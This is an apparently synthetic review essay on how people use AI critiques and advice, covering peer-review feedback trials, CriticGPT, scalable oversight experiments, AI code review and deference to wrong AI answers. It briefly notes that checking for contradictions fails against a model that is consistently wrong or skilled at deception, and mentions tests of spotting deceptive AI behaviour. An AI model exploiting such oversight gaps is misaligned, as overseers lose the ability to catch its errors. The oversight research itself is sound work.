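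The reviewers who updated adopted 12,222 suggestions, about 18% of all those the system made. A language model counted them, and it agreed with the researchers' own coding on 92% of a test set. The 18% average combines two very different responses, though it resembles ordinary egocentric discounting. Nearly three-quarters of recipients left their reviews essentially unchanged, while those who updated adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions they received. Adoption varied little with the kind of suggestion, from 14% to 18%. Reviewers seem to have decided first whether to reopen the review at all, which fits commitment better than doubts about particular comments. It also fits a lack of time, since reviewers who submitted close to the deadline were less likely to update than those who submitted early.

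Updated reviews grew by about 80 words on average, but the AI comments didn't cause all of that growth. Reviewers chose whether to update, and some people in the control group expanded their reviews without prompting. Reviews grew by an average of 21 words in the feedback group and 7 in the control group, so being selected for comments added 14 words on average. If the control reviewers who updated accounted for all of their group's growth, they added about 74 words each, which is close to 80. The comments may therefore have worked mainly by getting more people to revise rather than by making each revision longer.

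The revisions seem to have improved the reviews. Two AI researchers compared 100 updated reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. All the reviewers in this sample had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the comparison provides little evidence about lighter revisions. Thakkar and colleagues also cite research showing that people who evaluate reviews are influenced by the reviews' length.

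The comments had little effect on scores or acceptance decisions. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and average scores shifted by about the same amount in both. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers that had at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers that had none, a difference that could be due to chance. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer was in the feedback group, perhaps because there was more in those reviews to answer.

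The system didn't ask reviewers to change their minds about the papers, so these results don't show that they refused to. It never saw their scores, and it was instructed to leave comments about ratings alone. It rarely suggested that a reviewer had misunderstood a paper, because it had to be certain and quote the passage that proved it. In nearly half of its comments, it asked reviewers to make concerns about methods more specific, which they could do without changing their opinion of the paper. The labeler can't accept the comment on line 12 without reversing her mark, which may make her more reluctant than the reviewers were. However, she can also run the function to find out whether the comment is correct.

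### What the reviewers said

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people who had received AI feedback on their reviews and interviewed nine of them. Of those surveyed, 78.4% said they had considered revising their reviews, and 56.9% did revise them. The gap may exaggerate how many people abandoned a plan to revise, because some may only have considered it. The average answer to the question about considering a revision was 4.6 on a seven-point scale, not far above neutral.

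Even 56.9% is more than twice the update rate in the trial. People who volunteer for a survey about AI feedback have probably been more attentive to it than most, so the trial is the better guide to how often reviewers revise. The survey and interviews are more useful for learning why reviewers didn't revise.

Interviewees gave several reasons why reviewers might resist an AI's suggestions. One compared the AI to a critic and complained that "I've already finished my draft". Another said he was more confident in his own review than in the AI's suggestions. One interviewee imagined senior reviewers asking why an expert would need an AI to tell them how to review. One person who didn't revise attributed this to laziness.

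The most common complaint was that the AI's comments were generic. One reviewer had asked the authors for an extra experiment and explained why they should run it. The AI then suggested that he also ask them why they hadn't run it, which he found strange. Reviewers who ignored comments like that may have been right to do so.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (correlation −0.30, where 0 is no relationship and −1 is a perfect negative one). Reviewers' attitudes to AI had no significant relationship with whether they considered revising. These results suggest that confidence in one's own reviewing mattered more than dislike of AI.

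The evidence is weak, though. With 51 people, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.53 to −0.03. Chen and colleagues also tested several other characteristics, which raises the odds that one would look significant by chance. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect of attitudes to AI. Experienced reviewers may also have written better reviews that needed less revision, which the researchers couldn't check because they had no access to the confidential reviews.

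### No human critic for comparison

Neither ICLR study included a group that received the same comments from a person, so neither shows how much of the low uptake was due to the AI. A program chair who sent those comments might have persuaded 60% of reviewers to revise, or might have persuaded the same 27% because the reviewers would still have been busy volunteers who thought they had finished. A conference could find out by randomly varying the name on the comments, as the call-center experiment did, and telling reviewers the truth afterwards.

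*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Some reviewers could use language models to understand papers and polish their own writing, and others couldn't use them at all. The two policies led to almost identical scores and acceptance rates, although reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer when reviewers could use the models. But nobody received an unrequested critique of a finished review. Reviewers asked for the help themselves, and the rules forbade them to delegate criticism of the paper to a model.

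The ICML results may help explain those at ICLR. When the ICML organizers asked 16,824 reviewers which policy they preferred, only 16% chose the ban, while 34% preferred to have access to the models and the rest were happy with either. In a survey afterwards, reviewers most often reported using the models to polish text they had written themselves. Many reviewers evidently welcome an AI's help with their wording when they ask for it. At ICLR, about a year earlier, most did not use such help when it arrived unasked after they had submitted their reviews. This difference is what one would expect if timing and control matter more than a general dislike of AI, though the conferences differ in too many ways for the comparison to be a proper test.

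AAAI, a third large conference, had an AI write full reviews of submitted papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses to an optional survey of authors, reviewers and committee members. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This overall preference combines authors' opinions of critiques of their own papers with reviewers' and committee members' opinions of critiques of other people's papers. The survey also measured what people thought of the critiques, not what they did with them.

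### Too much faith in oneself or too little in the AI

When someone gives an AI's evidence too little influence, they may be underrating the AI or overrating themselves. Two experiments by overlapping teams of economists separate these by estimating two weights:

final log-odds = *a* × AI's evidence + *h* × person's own log-odds.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying odds in Bayes' rule. If the AI's evidence is independent of what the person already knows, both weights should be 1. An *a* below 1 means the person underrates the AI, and an *h* above 1 means the person is overconfident.

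Agarwal and colleagues applied a model of this kind to radiologists reading chest X-rays. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied members of the public who judged whether factual statements were true. The last column of the table applies the estimated weights to someone who puts the chance of a flaw at 20% and then receives AI evidence that should multiply the odds by eight. The column leaves base rates aside.

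| | Weight on the AI | Weight on own view | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with independent evidence | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 34% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 36% |

The radiologists and the fact-checkers both change their judgments little, but for different reasons. The radiologists mostly ignore what the AI adds, while the fact-checkers take the AI fairly seriously but are too sure of their initial view to move far from it.

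#### The radiologists

The radiology experiment involved 227 professionals and 324 past patients. The researchers judged accuracy against the assessments of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average.

Giving the AI too little weight can't fully explain that, because good evidence should still help a little even when it is underweighted. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that looks like clear evidence of disease, and the AI puts the chance of disease at 40%. If the disease is rare, 40% looks like further evidence for it. But if the AI normally gives about 90% for real cases with such a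 shadow, 40% is a reason for doubt. In about a fifth of the assessments, the AI's prediction should have moved the radiologist in the opposite direction from the one it suggested on its own.

This is why AI predictions made the radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain. It also means that simply urging them to trust the AI more could backfire, because they would give more weight to evidence they were misreading.

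#### The fact-checkers

In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements that were based on material from Wikipedia. They earned a bonus for accuracy and could look things up. For each statement, they saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the chance that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, statements rated at 70% were true about 70% of the time.

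People did better than the AI when it was unsure, getting 62% right when its estimate was 50%. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to copy it. Their own certainty was unreliable, since 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then used data from a second stage to estimate how much removing each bias would improve accuracy. Correcting people's overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for ideal reasoning. Correcting their underuse of the AI's evidence would raise it by only 0.1. Teaching people like these how often they are wrong might therefore help somewhat, but trying to build their trust in the AI would achieve almost nothing.

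Confident predictions also led people to spend less time on each statement, about 40% less when the AI was certain than when it gave a 50% chance. A critique that arrives after a judgment can't reduce the effort already put into it, but a labeler who knows that a critic will check her work may be less careful the first time, and then defend a mark she gave little thought to.

Overconfidence does more harm as models improve. The 2026 version of the paper estimates how the same people would do with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with access to web search. The model alone gets 86.4% of statements right, while people who see its estimates would get 83.0%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 73.3% and 74.1%, so people's judgment slightly improved on the older model's accuracy but would reduce the newer one's. The estimate assumes that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024,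 and they may have become more trusting since.

#### Why the two groups differ

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate their abilities but are more open to advice. That is plausible, but the experiments also used different tasks, AI systems and statistical methods, so expertise may not explain the difference. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so the radiologists may distrust advice in general, not just advice from AI. The national security professionals in Logg, Minson and Moore's experiment behaved similarly, giving little weight to advice from either people or algorithms.

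Neither experiment closely matches a critique of a finished judgment. The fact-checkers saw the AI's estimate before they answered, as did most of the radiologists who received its predictions. Only 35 radiologists assessed a set of patients alone and then reassessed the same patients with the AI. The results therefore show that people can underuse an AI's evidence before they commit to an answer. Commitment could increase this underuse, but these experiments don't show by how much.

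### When experts know something the AI doesn't

Some resistance from experts may be justified, even if it looks like stubbornness, because they may have information that the AI lacks. A radiologist might know that a patient has had a cough for weeks, and a reviewer might know that a vague remark refers to a problem every author in the field would recognize.

The radiology experiment gives this explanation some support. The AI saw only the X-ray, and radiologists became more accurate when they also received the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' judgments would have been more accurate than 86%, so the radiologists' judgments added useful information. When radiologists were already confident that a patient did not have a condition, seeing the AI's prediction made them less accurate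 on average.

But private knowledge doesn't explain all of their resistance. If radiologists resisted the AI's predictions because they knew the patient's history, they should have moved toward the predictions less when they had the history than when they didn't. The researchers found no significant difference. An ideal reasoner with the same private knowledge would also have gained a good deal from the AI, but the radiologists gained nothing on average.

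Another way to test the explanation is to see which advice experts reject. *Knowing About Knowing* distinguishes keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice from keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. Experts who know more than the AI should keep correct answers more often than other people do, without keeping wrong ones much more often.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 members of the public. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example by recognizing effort instead of just saying "good job". In each round of 20 judgments with AI help, GPT-4's suggestion was right 16 times and wrong four times. The paper's accuracy figures imply the following rates of agreement with the AI when it gave a verdict without an explanation:

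| | Tutors | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct verdicts they couldn't see | 75% | 78% |
| Agreed with correct verdicts they could see | 79% | 87% |
| Agreed with wrong verdicts they couldn't see | 52% | 54% |
| Agreed with wrong verdicts they could see | 66% | 76% |

The tutors overrode about a fifth of the AI's correct verdicts, compared with about an eighth for the public. They were also misled less often when it was wrong. But they were only slightly more selective. The tutors followed correct verdicts 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 11 points for the public, so they mostly just followed the AI less. Because the AI was usually right, the tutors gained less from seeing its verdicts. Their score rose by less than one point, to 70.3%, while the public's rose by nearly three, to 74.2%. Either group would have scored 80% by always following the AI.

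These tutors may not be a fair test of expertise. Their average age was 22, and without AI help they were no more accurate than the public (69.6% compared with 71.4%). Their training may have made them more confident without making them better at this task. The difference in how much the AI helped the two groups could also be due to chance. Participants saw the verdict alongside the praise, so the tutors weren't defending answers they had already given.

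On this evidence, experts sometimes have good reasons to resist an AI, but they also sometimes resist it when those reasons don't apply. The experienced ICLR reviewers may have been overconfident, or they may have known which comments to ignore. It is unknown which, because neither ICLR study separated the good comments from the bad among those the reviewers rejected.

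## AI critics that help labelers find errors in model outputs

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early experiment on whether AI critiques help labelers. Unlike the ICLR studies, it used planted errors, so the AI's comments could be checked against them.

Labelers read a summary of some aspect of a long passage and wrote as many critiques of the summary as they could. Some labelers also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, which they could copy and edit. A model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest, deliberately hiding a flaw in some of them.

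Labelers who had the model's help wrote about 50% more critiques and found the hidden flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers working alone. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged the critiques of them and found about the same share valid whether labelers had help (71%) or not (73%). Because assisted labelers wrote more critiques, they also submitted more invalid ones. The figures imply that valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

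Assisted labelers copied about as many of the model's critiques as unassisted labelers wrote in total, and they edited only 15% of the ones they copied. They must have written only about half as many of their own. Some may have copied a critique just to save typing when they had already noticed the flaw.

Assisted labelers also rated model-written summaries lower, with the average falling from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Nobody knew the right ratings, so it is unclear whether the lower average was more accurate. The model produced critiques even for flawless summaries, which could have lowered some ratings unfairly.

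### How CriticGPT worked

By 2024, McAleese and colleagues had moved from summaries to code. Contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers inserted bugs into the code. They could consult an existing AI critic, and the researchers asked them to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs harder to find.

Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, through RLHF. Contractors usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, which is another reason to check critiques against a bug known in advance instead of relying on people's opinions of them.

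CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone. Raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with natural errors that a labeler had already caught.

The researchers tested whether CriticGPT could help contractors by putting its comments into the contractors' reviews before they started. Contractors could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often edited them or added new ones.

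Contractors who used CriticGPT were less likely to omit a clear and severe problem from their critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques also contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own, though more than those of unassisted contractors. Raters preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone. The contractors' editing therefore removed false claims without clearly making the critiques better overall.

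### Catching more bugs and making more false claims

A critic that reports more problems will usually catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. Researchers measure this tradeoff using recall, the share of real bugs the critic catches, and precision, the share of its claims that are true.

In its full critique of the "/safedir" function, CriticGPT criticized the path test, but also criticized the function for opening files only for reading and for printing details of errors. McAleese and colleagues say that it overstated how serious these other issues were. A critic limited to one comment might have reported only the path test, but it would have to leave out a security hole if a function had two.

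The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the model. They generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticized.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique ranks higher, at 1.2 to 0.9, but with a bonus of 0.3 the long one does, at 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which bonus would help labelers most, because they would have had to collect a separate set of training data for each one to find out.

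Contractors using CriticGPT did better than any of these settings. Their critiques contained fewer false claims than the model's would have at the same level of comprehensiveness. Deleting comments at random would have removed comments about real bugs along with the false ones, so this result is evidence that the contractors accepted comments selectively. The evidence is weaker because the raters came from the same pool as the contractors, and a false comment that fooled both would have counted as true.

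The best balance also depends on what a mistake costs. Trębacz and colleagues write their test for whether OpenAI's newer code reviewer should post a comment as a formula. The comment's value is

p × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm,

where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does damage worth another 20 minutes. The comment is worth posting if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. If it concerns a security hole that would cost ten hours to deal with later, a 5% chance is enough.

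The company puts precision first in reviews that engineers read. It prefers to catch as many errors as possible in automated checks that help train models, because no engineer has to deal with the false alarms. Labelers fall between these cases because their ratings help train models, but they still have to read the comments.

### The 24% and 6% comparison

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on other kinds of ChatGPT training data, most of which didn't involve code. They started with answers that one labeler had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, they showed the answer and critique to a contractor. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

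The 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general, while the 24% applies only to those in which the critic had reported a problem, so the two figures don't show that the critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. If the critic was any good, the answers it flagged were worse to begin with, and contractors would have marked down more of them even without a critique.

Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers, and a second contractor working alone would mark down 60. The critic reports problems in 200 answers, including 30 of those 60. Unaided contractors would then mark down 15% of the flagged answers. When they see the critiques, they mark down 48, which is the observed 24%. Experts examine the 18 additional answers and find that 12 really have serious flaws and six do not. The gap of 18 percentage points then has three parts:

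| Part of the gap | What happened | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The critic picked out worse answers (6% to 15%) | 9 |
| Real detection | Critiques revealed flaws that contractors would have missed (12 of 200) | 6 |
| Persuasion | Critiques convinced contractors of flaws that weren't there (6 of 200) | 3 |

Only the 6% and 24% are real figures. The rest are assumptions, and different ones would divide the gap very differently. Selection would explain none of the gap if the critic had flagged all 1,000 answers, and all of it if the critic had flagged 250 that included all 60. In the second case, reading the critiques need not have led contractors to mark down more answers.

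The two groups of contractors also did slightly different jobs. One judged whether a critique had found a serious problem, while the other only rated the answer. Asking about a specific fault may draw attention to it even if the critique is unconvincing.

A better experiment would randomly show or hide the critique when contractors review flagged answers, to remove selection effects. Experts who didn't know which contractors had seen a critique could then check the answers to determine whether critiques helped contractors find real errors or merely persuaded them that errors existed.

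The same kind of selection affects newer datasets. In *Counsel* (2026), people checked AI judges' critiques of AI agents' work. To save effort, they reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged at least one error. Their answers can show how often a flag is right, but not how many errors the judges missed in the runs they didn't flag.

Even so, contractors agreed only 24% of the time that a critique had found a serious problem. Some of the rest were probably false and others trivial, but contractors may also have dismissed some that were right.

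### Blind raters and pre-filled reviews

These experiments don't test whether labelers discount a critique because an AI wrote it, since the raters who compared critiques did not know which came from a model. Hiding the source was a sensible way to measure quality, but the raters' preference for CriticGPT's critiques might have been weaker if they had known it.

The contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments were in a different position, but no comparison group edited the same comments under a colleague's name. Pre-filling the review also made acceptance the default, so a contractor in the 2024 experiment who ignored a comment submitted it, while a labeler in the 2022 experiment who ignored a critique left it out. If labelers ignored 30% of comments in both experiments, those comments would be counted as rejected in 2022 and accepted in 2024, even if the labelers trusted the critic equally.

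How often people keep a model's text is, by itself, weak evidence of how carefully they checked it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes datasets built from model drafts that people reviewed. In one dataset, the reviewers kept 97% of the drafts without changing the meaning, while in another they kept only 64% of the sets of evidence the model had chosen. The 97% could mean that the drafts were excellent or that the reviewers hurried. Adding a few drafts with known errors would help show which.

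To separate trust from the effect of the default, an experimenter could vary whether the comments are attributed to an AI or a colleague, and whether they start in the labeler's review or have to be added. If labelers discount AI critiques, they should include fewer comments when these are attributed to an AI than when they are attributed to a colleague, under either default.

McAleese and colleagues' main evaluation also can't show how often a critic leads people to reject sound code, because all the code in it had known bugs. This rate matters a great deal when most answers are sound, as the earlier flag calculations showed.

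### Choosing the right answer

A labeler who finds more faults won't necessarily reach better verdicts. McAleese and colleagues tested this with difficult programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed a set of tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them.

The researchers suspect the task was too hard for the critic. They had generated many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but the critic had only one attempt at each pair. The critic was also an early version. The ban on running code probably mattered too, because it stopped contractors from testing the claims in the critiques.

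People who struggle to check an answer might find it easier to judge critiques of it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full time as data annotators. Participants at the first level answered multiple-choice questions. Those at the second level saw two earlier answers with their reasoning and gave their own answers. Participants at the third level also saw two critiques of the earlier answers.

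When people wrote everything, accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 66% at the first level to 83% at the second and 91% at the third. But each final answer at the third level drew on the work of five people. With about the same amount of work, a majority vote among critiques scored 87%. On three of the five tests, judging critiques beat such a vote by no more than about one percentage point.

The researchers then had AI models write the answers and critiques, using two sizes of Qwen2.5, an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are the percentages of questions that the AI and the participants got right:

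| Test and model | AI's answers | People alone | People shown AI answers | Also shown AI critiques | Also shown critiques of the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

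Wen and colleagues conclude that critiques of this kind let people oversee an AI that is better at the task than they are. People who saw the AI's answers scored higher than the answers did on their own, but most of their improvement over working alone came from seeing the answers. The reported scores are consistent with 64-question tests, which would mean that adding AI critiques raised three scores by two, one and five questions and lowered a fourth by two. Changes that small could easily be due to chance.

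These critiques also differed from a comment on a specific line because each one compared two answers and ended with an answer of its own. Participants were therefore partly combining several opinions, and could score well by noticing which answer came up most often.

### People as the critics

In the recent project *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, the critic is a person instead of an AI. A model drafts a caption of several hundred words, a trained person writes a critique, and the model rewrites the caption. Models write fluently but can confuse left with right or describe a moving camera as still. In a preliminary study, annotators found it faster and less tiring to point out such mistakes than to write or edit the captions themselves.

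The project also pays annotators a bonus when a reviewer finds no errors in their work, and pays reviewers a bonus for each valid correction, which gives both a reason to check carefully. A similar payment could encourage labelers to question pre-filled comments, though it might also encourage nitpicking if nobody checked the corrections.

To test how good AI critiques were, the researchers trained the same model on critiques from different sources and measured how often it picked the better of two captions. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 89.8% after training on the experts' critiques that a second person had checked, 73.1% after training on the experts' critiques before that check, and 62.0% after training on critiques by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

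False claims seemed to do more damage than omissions. When the researchers put errors into the expert critiques, the score fell to 47.1%, compared with 56.6% when they removed a correction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many of the false claims replaced correct ones. The test may also favor the human critics, since the "better" captions were based on expert critiques.

### How good current critics are

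In early 2025, Recchia and colleagues found that experts still beat the best models at identifying flaws in some of their datasets, which cover subjects from medicine to coding. Models have improved a great deal since then, and code critics can now do more than CriticGPT, which saw only a question and a short answer. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer that could read the whole codebase and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change.

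More capable models haven't removed the trade-off. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code reviews, tested Anthropic's Opus 5 as a reviewer in 2026. The setting that found the most issues had a precision of only 26.4% across all its comments and produced 110 nitpicks. Increasing the model's reasoning effort didn't consistently improve its reviews. This is a vendor's own test, and another company might classify comments as useful or nitpicks differently.

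A very precise critic could also create false confidence. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. OpenAI's reviewer deliberately leaves out some doubtful findings, so an absence of comments is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

### What developers do with AI comments

Developers now receive AI critiques on a very large scale. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Estimates of how often developers act on such comments vary widely, largely because researchers count different things:

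| Source | What counted as acting on the critique | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the comment as resolved | 71% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code in response | 53% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code, or something close to it, stayed in the final version | 17% |

The first figure comes from *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which studied 54,713 AI comments on 341 open-source projects. The rate ranged from 55% for OpenAI's Codex to 73% for GitHub's Copilot. But a developer can mark a comment as resolved after either fixing the fault or deciding to ignore it. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes repairing a fault from closing the discussion or applying a suggested edit. CriticGPT's partial fix for the path test, for example, would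 count as an applied edit but not a full repair.

In OpenAI's figures, authors changed the code after 53% of comments on code that people had written, but after only 46% of comments on code that Codex had written entirely. If pride in their own work were the main reason people resisted comments, they should have been more willing to correct Codex's code than their own. However, the comments may not have been equally good in both cases.

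*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a study of 300 open-source projects, reports the lowest figure. Developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of 25,673 from human reviewers. The gap was almost as large for suggestions about defects, where developers adopted 16.7% from AI reviewers and 53.7% from human reviewers.

This result may overstate how strongly developers discount AI, because the AI and human suggestions differed. AI reviewers proposed specific code in 57% of their conversations and human reviewers in only 21%, so the humans may have saved their suggestions for clearer cases. A human reviewer may also have the power to block a change, which gives the developer another reason to comply. Code became larger and more complex after developers adopted AI suggestions than after they adopted human ones, so some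 reluctance may have been sensible.

The 16.6% figure also doesn't show that developers gave AI suggestions too little weight, since that depends on how many were worth adopting and whether developers picked the good ones.

The developers' replies give some idea of why they leave comments unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of such comments. In 114, the developer had accepted the criticism. In 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, often because of something about the project that the AI didn't know. In 67, the developer said the AI was wrong. Many of these developers evidently had specific objections rather than simply dismissing a machine. But developers had replied to only about 7% of all the unresolved comments, and may never have read the rest.

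## Deference to wrong AI help and ways to reduce it

Developers who ignore an AI's comments may miss real bugs, but people can also make mistakes by accepting false comments. Deference means adopting an AI's judgment because the AI made it, without checking that particular judgment. This can be sensible when a labeler can't check a comment and knows that the critic is usually right. Researchers can't observe why someone agreed with an AI, so they look at cases where the AI is wrong and either count how often people follow it or compare people who had its help with people who had no AI help.

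Overall accuracy can hide deference because it is an average of two very different things:

accuracy = p × accuracy where the AI is right + (1 − p) × accuracy where the AI is wrong,

where *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time. A labeler who copies it scores 75%. Another labeler gets 80% of cases right where the AI is right and 40% where it is wrong, so she scores 70%. The copier has the better score, but the developer already had the AI's answers and learns nothing from him. In every 100 cases, the second labeler catches 10 of the AI's 25 errors, though she also overrules it 15 times when it was right. Her work is valuable if someone can settle the disagreements, and harmful if her verdicts simply replace the AI's.

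### Questioning a model that is usually right

To study confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People made a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly.

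Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but copying its direct answers would have scored 75%. People answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, or 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time on the questions it got right.

Even the 37.5% figure overstates how well people judged the model's answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

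Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate where the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but there was no significant evidence that they had improved more than the others.

The people who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities. Their Brier scores, which penalize confidence in wrong answers, averaged 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others (lower is better). The others trusted the model more, and this usually helped their scores because the model was usually right. With a less accurate model, the same confidence would have hurt their scores badly.

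#### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

In the second study, people had more time and could check the AI's answers. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to test its answer.

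The list of suggested questions didn't help. People who received it scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped.

Doing their own research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among the freelancers who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that whenever people found support for one of the model's claims, they became more confident in its conclusion. A long answer gives them many chances to find such support. For example, one of GPT-4's answers broke a Lojban sentence into its parts. Someone who looked up the first few words and found the translations correct might trust the rest, even if the mistake was in the last word.

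Alternatively, the questions may have been hard enough for web searches to mislead anyone. Ten other people researched them without seeing any AI answers and scored 73% on average, about the same as the freelancers with GPT-4's help. But two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 freelancers. The group was tiny and not randomly assigned, so this is only a hint that GPT-4's answers held some good researchers back.

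### Which parts of the AI's output to show

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the form of the help matters. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate, and different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right about 60% of them, and raters working alone did better.

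| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's judgment | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| A debate between two outputs with opposite judgments | No significant change | No significant change |

Evidence alone was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It improved ratings where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Perhaps a page the fact-checker misread still helped people who read it properly. The debate avoided harm too, but it didn't help where the AI was right, and raters may have ignored it.

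The results for the full output show why the average effect is a poor guide. The full output raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points where the AI was right. If the AI is right 60% of the time, a drop of about 22 points where it is wrong would cancel that gain. If the same gain and loss applied across all the sentences in the study, 88% of which the AI judged correctly, the full output would raise accuracy by about 10 points. A developer who tested it on everyday cases could therefore conclude that it worked very well, then give it to raters for difficult cases, where it leaves their average accuracy unchanged.

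The results also changed as raters gained experience. In a later round with people from the same pool, unassisted accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped these raters on the difficult sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate overall. Experienced raters may therefore need different help from new ones.

Jain and colleagues got their best results by also limiting which cases people judged. They kept the AI's rating where it was confident and used a majority vote of human raters for the other 280 sentences. When the raters saw only evidence, this method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, which isn't always the case. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*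 that, on tests of spotting deceptive behavior by an AI, the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

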